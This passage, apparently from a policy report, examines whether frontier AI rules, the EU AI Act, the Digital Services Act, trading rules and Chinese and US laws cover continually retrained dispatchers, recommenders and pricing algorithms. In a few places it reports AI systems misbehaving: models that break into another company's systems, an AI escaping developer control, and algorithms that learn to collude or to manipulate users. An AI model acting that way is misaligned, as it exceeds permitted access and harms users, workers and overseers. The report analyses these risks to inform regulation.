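| What Uber keeps per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' own costs, such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and lost money on others.

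Binns and colleagues found that Uber now takes a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, although its mean percentage cut has stayed stable, as Uber says. Suppose one passenger pays £8 and another pays £40. If Uber takes 25% of each fare, it gets £12 in total. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the average percentage is still 25%, but Uber gets £16.80.

Binns and colleagues attribute the variation in Uber's cut directly to dynamic pricing. But they say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. In the table, pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by only 3% without it, so most of the drop came from longer waits between trips. Drivers in the study blamed an influx of new drivers, which could lengthen waits under any pricing system.

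The sample is also small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The participants joined through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

### Company decisions and learned behaviour

People at Uber chose to raise the commission, to separate fares from pay, and to stop showing drivers what passengers had paid. Those decisions explain why Uber's cut could vary, but not why it is higher on expensive trips. Staff may have written that pattern into the pricing rules, or a model may have learned it because it raised profit. The drivers' records don't show which happened.

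Binns and colleagues also trained models to predict a trip's pay from its length, timing and other features. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in 2022 pay, but one trained on 2022 trips did worse on 2023 pay than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 trips then explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay. A sudden break followed by stability fits a rule change better than gradual learning. But a model trained on 2017 trips still explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay, so part of the break may come from the records, which Uber changed in early 2022.

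Learned behaviour may matter more in future. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Uber's managers would have chosen that goal, but a model optimised for it could learn on its own which drivers accept low offers.

Drivers also respond to what they believe the software does. One told Binns and colleagues that a driver who rejects two jobs and then gets no more offers thinks, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". The belief that refusals are penalised benefits the company even if the dispatcher never penalises one.

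### What data would settle it?

Almost all performance figures for dispatch and inventory systems come from the companies that run them, and most are averages. Uber now tells drivers its average cut for each week, but not its cut on each trip. To look for a learned strategy, researchers would need the fare and pay for every offer, the other matches the software considered, its estimate of whether the driver would accept, and the driver's answer. They would also need the dates of model updates and of price changes made by staff, to separate the effects of the two.

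Measuring slow effects on drivers' habits would require keeping some cities on an older dispatch system for months. A retailer could test for effects on its suppliers by varying the size of its orders at random and recording whether later prices and delivery times changed.

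## Which of these systems do frontier AI rules cover?

Frontier AI rules cover almost none of the systems described so far. The main rules apply to a model only if it is general-purpose and was trained with more than a stated amount of compute. The pricing and trading algorithms that learned to collude in simulations are far too small to reach the compute threshold. The largest advertising models probably reach it, at least in the EU, but a model that only predicts clicks is not general-purpose, however much compute it uses. Recommenders built on language models are harder to classify because they might meet both conditions.

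### Why the rules count compute

Legislators wanted a test that a company could apply before a model exists. Nobody can measure what a model can do until someone has trained it. But a company that plans a large training run has to reserve the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much arithmetic the run will take. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute also has the advantage of combining the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. For many language models, that number is about

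C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens therefore uses about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and says it may change its approach. Similarly, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, requires state officials to review its definitions every year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must consider whether a test is simple, whether a developer can apply it before training or deployment, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

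This reasoning fits a language model, whose developer plans one very large training run, better than a continually retrained system, whose training has no planned end. A team that budgets for next month's updates may never have had a reason to add up the last three years of updates.

The best-known early rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same number.

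### The two conditions in each law

| Rule | Compute | Kind of model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text, and does many tasks well | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Must already be general-purpose | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Broad training data, general output, many uses | In force since January 2026 |
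| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Almost identical to California's | In force from January 2027 |
| US federal law | None | None | Drafts only |

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission added the compute figure and the list of outputs as a practical guide. The Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academics and non-profits doing research. Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

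The guide can be wrong, and coverage then depends on how general the model actually is. The Commission describes several narrow models that each used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A chess program and a weather model fall outside the rules because neither generates language or turns text into images or video. A speech transcription model produces text, so it meets both parts of the guide, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, the rules cover a model below 10^23 FLOP if it is unusually general.

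The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, but in either case the model must be general-purpose. This excludes a feed ranker that isn't general-purpose, even if it has a billion users, although the definition of systemic risk mentions a model's "reach".

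The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026 (see the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*, 2025). But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

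If years of updates gave a feed ranker broad abilities that nobody had planned, EU and California law could treat it differently. The EU definition of a general-purpose model depends on what a model can do, so the ranker could qualify. California's definition depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do, so unplanned abilities might not count.

New York came close to a broader rule. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from such a model. As the law firm describes it, this version did not require a model to be general-purpose, so a large enough advertising model could have qualified, and so could smaller models distilled from it. Amendments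 signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the definition with California's, almost word for word. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress has so far produced only drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft would also override state laws, so the California and New York definitions may not last.

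### How much compute do these systems use?

The systems that learned the clearest strategies took very little compute to train. The trading algorithms in Dou and colleagues' first study needed up to 50 billion periods to settle. At a generous 100 operations per period, that is 5 × 10^12 operations, or one twenty-billionth of the lower EU threshold. Even the billion-parameter version of Amazon's warehouse-robot model would take an estimated 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold.

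Large recommenders are a different matter. Zhai and colleagues' biggest ranking model at Meta used nearly as much compute in a year as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's newer advertising model, GEM, probably uses far more. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of each chip, and *U* is the share of that peak in use. Meta says GEM trains on "several thousand" of the latest chips. Assuming 4,000 chips, a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 22.5% utilisation, the midpoint of Meta's reported range, the rate is

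4,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.225 ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Continuous training at this rate would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 14 hours, 10^25 in about 57 days and 10^26 in about 19 months. Meta does not publish the exact number of chips or the length of training, so all three times depend on guesses.

Meta doesn't name the chip either. The assumed speed matches the peak of Nvidia's B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the assumption is plausible but not certain. Meta reports that one of its routines reached 1.145 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which rules out the older H100 because the Commission uses a peak of 0.989 × 10^15 for that chip. But Meta also says the routine kept the chip's main arithmetic units about 97% busy, which would put the practical limit at only about 1.2 × 10^15. One possible reason for this low limit is that Meta caps the power of at least some of these chips.

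The assumed speed could also be too low. Meta does some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. The next table therefore varies the speed as well as the number of chips and their utilisation.

| Assumptions | FLOP per second | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips, 1.2 × 10^15, 20% | 4.8 × 10^17 | 2.4 days | 8 months | 6.6 years |
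| 4,000 chips, 2.25 × 10^15, 22.5% | 2.0 × 10^18 | 14 hours | 57 days | 19 months |
| 8,000 chips, 4.5 × 10^15, 25% | 9.0 × 10^18 | 3 hours | 13 days | 4 months |

GEM has almost certainly passed 10^23 FLOP. At the lowest estimate of its training rate, it would pass that threshold in 24 days even if it trained only a tenth of the time. It has probably also passed 10^25, if all its training counts towards one total. Whether it has passed California's threshold of 10^26 depends on the assumptions. If the rate rose smoothly to the middle estimate over the 12 months in which Meta reports fourfold growth, the year's total would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a third of that threshold.

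Meta could replace this range with a much better figure from its own records. The Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%, but the highest rate in the table is about 19 times the lowest.

### Do successive retrainings count as one model?

In the EU, later training often counts toward a model's compute total. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. It treats any later training by the same company as part of the same model, even after the model goes on the market. Providers must track compute throughout and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. If these rules applied to GEM, its total would grow with every update.

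Retraining from scratch would presumably create a new model whose compute total starts at zero. Suppose two companies each spend 4 × 10^24 FLOP per quarter training a recommender. The first keeps updating the same parameters and passes 10^25 FLOP in the third quarter, while the second starts over with new parameters every quarter and so would never pass it. The guidelines, written with language models in mind, don't address this case.

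Many systems combine the two methods, as Netflix does with daily updates and occasional large training passes. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a company reuses, so the total for a large pass that starts from last month's weights includes the compute used to produce them.

A company could still argue that updates to a live system don't count toward the compute total. The Act's preamble says the total includes methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and a feed ranker's updates mostly come after deployment. The Commission's instruction to monitor compute throughout a model's life suggests that these updates do count. But its guidelines aren't binding, so a court would have to settle the dispute.

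Distillation is a clearer case of compute not carrying over, because the Commission doesn't add the large model's compute to the small one's total. GEM's compute would therefore not count toward the smaller ad models that learn from its predictions. It would count toward a model that reused part of GEM's network, because that model would contain some of GEM's weights. The original RAISE Act treated distillation more strictly, but amendments removed that part of the definition.

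California's rule is more ambiguous because it adds later "material modifications" to the total without defining the term. ByteDance's recommender updates some of its parameters about every minute. A year of these updates might well be material, even though no single one seems to be. A regulator could also argue that the original training run never ended, in which case every update would count.

### Why the kind of model decides the matter

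GEM's compute doesn't exclude it from the EU rules, and Meta's keeping it in-house probably doesn't either. The rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is used in "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service" to others, or in internal processes that affect people's rights. Meta uses GEM to train the models that deliver its ads, so GEM would very likely count as placed on the market.

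Lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers models that a company does not release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out arguments on both sides. The Act exempts research and development before a model enters use. Apollo Research thinks this exemption ends once the company deploys the model, even internally, but says some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models.

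The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that the broadest confirmed role belonged to a research model OpenAI had never released, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Coverage is easier to argue for a production recommender, because such a system already helps provide a service to the public.

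The remaining test is what kind of model GEM is. It only predicts how people will respond to ads, so it resembles the weather model in the Commission's example. Meta calls GEM a "foundation model" in the sense that many other advertising models learn from it. California uses the same term, but its definition requires general output and a wide range of uses.

The next table applies the EU test to systems from earlier sections.

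| System | Over 10^23 FLOP? | Generates language, or images or video from text? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pricing and trading algorithms using Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Amazon's DeepFleet | Probably not | No | No |
| Meta's GEM | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Kuaishou's OneRec | Not published | No, it generates codes for existing videos | No |
| YouTube's PLUM | Almost certainly, if Gemini's training counts | It can still write text | Unclear |
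| Pricing agents built on GPT-4 or Claude | Yes, through the language model | Yes | Yes, the language model is |

In the last case, the rules cover the language model but mostly don't cover the shop that uses it to set prices. OpenAI or Anthropic has to document and assess the model. A shop that tries several prompts and keeps the most profitable one doesn't retrain anything, so it doesn't become a provider, even if that prompt leads to collusion.

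### A recommender built on a language model

Frontier AI rules may or may not cover PLUM, the YouTube recommender that Google built from its language model Gemini 1.5. The European Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as a continuation of the same model. On this reading, PLUM is a version of Gemini, and Google's duties for Gemini extend to it. Google might not have to meet those duties yet, because it released Gemini 1.5 in 2024 and the Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

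On the opposite reading, whether the rules cover PLUM depends on what it can do now. It can still write text, but the Commission's examples suggest that this isn't enough. One example is a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, though not consistently over even a brief conversation. The Commission excludes it if sound effects are all it does well. If training on viewing histories left PLUM unable to do much besides recommend videos, it would be excluded for the same reason. Google could give PLUM and the original Gemini the same general tests to see how much ability remains, but the guidelines set no pass mark.

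California's test probably excludes PLUM more easily, because Google designed PLUM to choose videos rather than to produce general output, which is what Gemini was designed for. The compute used to train Gemini would count towards PLUM's total only if PLUM were still a foundation model.

The issue applies less strongly to X's ranker, because copying Grok-1's design added no training compute. If X had also started from Grok-1's weights, the compute used to train them would count.

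Under a separate EU rule, a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission chose this share as a sign that the modification had significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Suppose a shopping site builds a recommender on an open language model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The site would become a provider after using 2 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. At 1% of the middle rate estimated for GEM, this would take about three years of continuous updates.

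If the site doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the original model in this example had no systemic risk, the site would pass the lower limit after only 19 days. The date the site takes on legal duties could therefore depend on whether the original developer published the model's compute.

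The guidelines also don't specify whether three years of small updates count as one modification or many. The site may never reach a third if each update counts separately, but it eventually will if they count together, even though its engineers wouldn't regard any of the changes as a new model.

Further training could also take the recommender out of the rules. As the site trains it on more shopping data, it gets closer to the one-third limit but becomes more likely to lose the broad abilities that made it a general-purpose model. A company that used a great deal of compute to produce a very specialised recommender might therefore have no duties under these rules.

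Even a company that does become a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. It takes on the heavier duties, including notifying the European Commission, only if the original model posed a systemic risk. The Commission expects most modifications to stay below the limit. The law firm Cooley advises companies that retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

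Whatever PLUM's status, the Commission would supervise it under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Commission authority over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms. The Commission will first draw on the risk assessments and audits that these platforms already have to produce under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

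### What company frameworks and audits would examine

California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which only has to cover their frontier models but may cover other systems too. A company that trains both a frontier language model and a feed-ranking system could therefore comply without mentioning the feed-ranking system.

These frameworks cover internal use. According to the text in AGORA, developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, and must normally send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. But they must publish a report on a new frontier model only when they make it available to others. A company that used a frontier model solely to choose which posts to show could argue that it had never made the model available to others, and so didn't have to publish a report.

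Even a recommender that counted as a frontier model would face an assessment aimed at other dangers. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. A ranker that gradually changed what users believed would not fit this definition. Petrol-pricing software that added three cents per litre at thousands of stations would not fit it either, even if drivers paid more than $1 billion extra in total, because the cost wouldn't come from a single incident.

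Audit proposals also focus on frontier developers. The original RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the March amendments dropped this, and California never required it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the House draft would require federal audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta isn't on that list, and because the audits cover frontier labs, they wouldn't obviously extend to the feeds that X and YouTube run.

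California's annual review of its definitions could lower the compute threshold. But under the law, the review should keep "frontier model" aimed at foundation models at the frontier of AI development. A lower threshold would cover more language models but still leave out GEM.

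## What do other laws require when a system is retrained?

Laws on employment, credit, large platforms, trading and medical software cover many systems that frontier AI rules miss, because they apply based on what a system does rather than how much compute was used to train it. But few treat routine retraining as a change that needs review. None of the laws below explicitly requires a company to test whether its system has learned a strategy, though the EU's trading rules come fairly close.

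| Rules | What brings a system into scope | Which changes need review | Must anyone test for learned strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as scoring credit or assigning work | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | No, but providers must limit biased feedback loops |
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform with over 45 million monthly EU users | New functions likely to have a critical impact on risks | No |
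| EU algorithmic trading rules | Software that sets the terms of trading orders | "Substantial" updates | Partly, through tests for unintended behaviour |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | A bank's quantitative models | Material changes | No |
| China's recommendation rules | Feeds, search, dispatch and similar services | Changes to the details a company has filed | No, but companies must review their models regularly |
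| US state laws | Shared pricing software, personalised prices, feeds for minors | None | No |
| US medical software plans | Software that counts as a medical device | Changes outside an approved plan | No |

### Which uses are high-risk in the EU?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply however little compute a system took to train. An annex lists these uses in eight areas. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, placing targeted job advertisements, and allocating work "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

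Ride-hailing dispatchers are the most likely of the systems in earlier sections to qualify. A dispatcher that uses each driver's record to estimate whether they will refuse a ride arguably allocates work based on individual behaviour. It would be easier to argue that a dispatcher using only place and time does not qualify. The list does not include ranking feeds, pricing petrol, trading securities or ordering stock.

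Ad delivery is harder to classify because the list depends on a system's intended purpose, as its provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Meta's advertising models deliver job ads along with every other kind, so Meta could argue that the models aren't intended for recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include practical examples.

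In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reported, but the final Act left them out. The Act does list systems intended to influence how people vote, but a feed that shifted votes as a side effect of being optimized for engagement wouldn't have that intended purpose. Tests based on intention have this weakness in general, because nobody intended the strategies that a system learns.

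Some lawyers think profiling could also bring recommenders under the high-risk rules. A provider can normally avoid those rules if its system has a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the 2026 amendments simplified but kept, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). This exemption doesn't apply to any system that profiles people. Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, points out that EU data protection law defines profiling very broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their preferences and interests. Nearly all personalised recommenders meet that definition.

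The argument brings back fewer recommenders than it might seem to. Nannini quotes the Act as covering systems that fall within any of the listed areas, but the enacted text covers only the listed uses. Profiling removes an exemption from a system already on the list and doesn't add new systems to it. A job site that ranks candidates would therefore lose the exemption. A music app would never have needed it, because it isn't on the list. Nannini mainly objects that the rule treats helpful personalisation and harmful manipulation alike. He would have courts weigh how much a system affects a decision, whether the outcome can be reversed, how transparent the system is, and how much control users keep. Those factors would describe a manipulative recommender much better than "profiling" does, but they would still apply only to listed uses.

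Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks for as long as the system is in use, keep its logs for at least six months, and document what it is "designed to optimise for". If the system keeps learning after launch, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This is the only requirement in the Act that deals directly with the feedback loop. But it covers only bias, so it might not apply to a dispatch system that gradually led all its drivers to accept worse rides, since that system might treat every group of drivers the same.

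One of the Act's bans goes further and applies to every kind of AI system, including feeds. Since February 2025 it has been illegal to use AI with manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In its guidelines on the ban, the Commission recognises that a system may learn such techniques in training without its provider intending it. But the ban does not require anyone to look for them, so enforcing it would depend on someone discovering what the system had learned.

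### When does retraining require a new assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For every listed area except biometrics, the provider does this without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

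Routine retraining may or may not count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, considers a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants. If the retailer also starts to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, the answer is less clear, even though the model's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The answer is also less clear if the retailer adjusts the scoring weights in a settings menu without changing the model.

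The Act lets providers of systems that keep learning declare changes in advance. These changes don't count as substantial modifications if the first assessment covers them and the technical documents describe them. CERRE adds that later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make that assessment. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

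A hypothetical hiring model shows why the baseline matters. It shortlists men more often than women by 1 percentage point, and its provider has declared that retraining may widen the gap to 3 points. Each nightly update adds 0.01 points. A check against the previous night's version would find nothing, yet the gap would reach the limit after 200 nights. The legal definition refers back to the first assessment, so this accumulated change should count. But the provider will notice it only if it keeps comparing new versions with the original.

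Changing one system can also affect others that haven't changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and others use that rating to advise on anaesthesia and set alarms on the ward. A planned update to the first system may need no new assessment, but it could give the others inputs outside the range their makers tested. Meta's advertising models have a similar structure, because hundreds of smaller models learn from GEM, although the high-risk rules probably don't apply to them.

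### A dispatcher retrained every night since 2025

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them for listed uses until 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They also confirmed lenient treatment for systems already in use by then.

Suppose a delivery company has used an AI dispatcher since January 2025 and retrains it every night. The dispatcher assigns jobs partly according to how often each courier has refused work, which is a listed use. By 2 December 2027, it will have been updated more than 1,000 times without requiring an assessment under these rules. It will remain exempt after that date unless the company makes "significant changes" to the dispatcher's design.

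The law doesn't define that phrase, as the law firm COBALT notes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the condition as being "substantially modified". That is a natural reading, but a substantial modification is defined by comparison with the first conformity assessment, and this dispatcher has never had one. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation, which says companies may go on selling individual units of the same "type and model" while the design stays the same. This makes sense for a device sold in thousands of copies but is a poor fit for a single dispatcher whose parameters differ every morning.

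The Act's list of technical documents may be the best clue to what "design" means. Under design specifications, it includes the system's general logic, its key design choices and what it optimises for, but not the learned parameters. If "design" excludes those parameters, the company's position would be roughly as follows.

| What happens after 2 December 2027 | Does the exemption end? |
|---|---|
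| The dispatcher retrains nightly with the same code | Probably not |
| Engineers replace the model with a transformer | Probably |
| Managers reward it for couriers' work over a month instead of a shift | Probably, because it now optimises for something else |
| It learns to make couriers accept worse jobs | Probably not, because nobody changed the design |

The last row describes a learned strategy, and it is the case couriers would most want reviewed. A regulator could argue that a system which behaves very differently no longer has the same design, regardless of its code. The text allows that argument, but the regulator would first need evidence of the new behaviour, and the high-risk rules would not require the exempt company to collect any.

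A competitor that launched an identical dispatcher on 3 December 2027 would have to comply from the first day. The older company therefore has a reason to keep its architecture and rely on retraining to improve it, which is the pattern most likely to produce capability creep. If it redesigned the dispatcher, it would need a full conformity assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) makes the same point about any significant design change. In that assessment, the company could declare nightly retraining as a planned change. Exempt systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

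### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers feeds directly. At least once a year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, including those to elections, public health, children and users' mental wellbeing, and consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute. They must also reduce these risks, for instance by testing and adapting their algorithms, and pay for an annual independent audit. As Nannini describes, they also have to explain the main parameters of each recommender in their terms and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling.

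These duties concern effects, so they cover influence that nobody planned. If a platform's feed was harming teenagers, the platform could not excuse itself by showing that the model had learned the harmful behaviour on its own.

Retraining doesn't trigger a new assessment, however. Between annual reviews, a platform must reassess only before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. ByteDance's recommender updates every minute, so it could go through around 525,000 versions in a year without requiring a new assessment. A platform could also write an honest assessment without asking whether its ranker gives up views now to gain more later, because the Act specifies which harms to consider but not which mechanisms.

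The most advanced case about recommender design concerns TikTok. The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings almost two years later. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users. The Commission wants TikTok to change the service's basic design, including the recommender. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in May that the findings were still preliminary. It put the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover, which it estimated at over €30 billion, so the fine could reach about €1.8 billion.

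The same proceedings include an inquiry into "rabbit holes", in which recommendations draw users further into one kind of content. This inquiry is closer to the question of learned influence, and it had produced no findings when PPC Land (2026) reviewed the case in February. The Commission had moved faster on TikTok's advertising transparency, a matter it closed by accepting binding commitments, and on deceptive interface designs at Meta, where it had brought charges. Investigators can see an interface directly, but they can't easily tell from a ranker's parameters why it shows a particular video.

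Architecture changes attract regulators' attention. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the platform's publicly announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. If a ranker acquired new behaviour through retraining, there would be no announcement.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI built into these platforms under the AI Act, and it can now demand information and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. But an ordinary feed isn't high-risk, so the office has little to enforce against it beyond the ban on harmful manipulation.

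### Trading algorithms and bank models

EU trading law has required tests of automated systems since 2018. The rules cover any software, AI or not, that decides with little or no human involvement whether to place an order or on what terms. They would cover a Q-learning trader small enough to run on a laptop if a firm used it to trade.

Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm that executes orders, a firm must test it away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must approve it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once. It must also review its systems every year, and the review must include a stress test at twice the busiest volume of the previous six months.

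The ban on unintended behaviour is the closest these laws come to a test for learned strategies. But the rules don't define a substantial update in terms of retraining, so a firm could reasonably decide that an overnight change in parameters isn't one. The rules also require a record of who made and who approved each material change to the software, but no person makes the change when an algorithm learns to hold back its orders.

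The tests may miss strategic capabilities. A test on past prices includes no rivals that react, so an algorithm that had learned to collude, like those in Dou and colleagues' simulation, would appear harmless. The stress test measures whether the system can handle a high volume of messages, which has little to do with strategy.

Firms must also monitor their own orders for signs of market manipulation. This could catch an algorithm that had learned to spoof, and EU market abuse law can treat misleading orders as manipulation because of their effects, without proof of intent. Collusion would be harder to spot because each firm sees only its own orders, and a trader that colludes by placing smaller orders looks cautious.

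In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators asked banks to have models validated by people who hadn't built them, to validate material changes, and to review each model at least once a year. They defined a model broadly enough to include a lending formula, a price forecast or a neural network. The guidance wasn't law, and it didn't apply to hedge funds or technology companies.

This guidance was meant to protect banks from bad models, but a model that had learned to influence people might look very good. Back-testing, one of the standard checks, compares a model's forecasts with what happened. A performatively stable loan model could pass this check because it fits defaults that its own predictions helped to cause. A pricing model that had learned to collude would show steady profits and few surprises.

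### China's filing rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms as a category since March 2022. The rules cover personalised feeds, search, ranking, dispatch and several other uses, so they apply to more of the systems in earlier sections than any other law here. ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and DiDi all operate under them.

Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the provider uses it, and a self-assessment report. If those details change, the provider must update them within ten working days. Retraining would rarely change them, because a feed ranker keeps the same function when its parameters change.

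The rules on conduct are more relevant. Companies must regularly review their models, data and results, and may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms must protect workers' rights when algorithms assign orders and set pay.

A regular review could uncover a learned strategy, but the rules don't prescribe a review method or a way to distinguish addiction from loyalty, either of which could raise the reward of Kuaishou's retention system. The Chinese regulator can inspect algorithms and require changes, so the outcome depends heavily on what its inspectors choose to examine, and outsiders know little about those choices.

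### US state laws on prices and feeds

Tacit collusion is legal under most competition law, including that of the US and the EU. Prosecutors generally need to prove an agreement or some form of coordination, and algorithms that learn to collude on their own may involve neither.

California has narrowed this gap for shared software. Since January 2026, its antitrust law has specifically covered any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one in a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case. New York has banned landlords from coordinating rents through software.

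If California's law applied to the German petrol stations, it might cover two neighbours that used the same vendor's program, provided there was a conspiracy or coercion, but not two that had each built their own. So the state laws mainly address shared software, and don't change how the law treats collusion that programs learn independently, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation.

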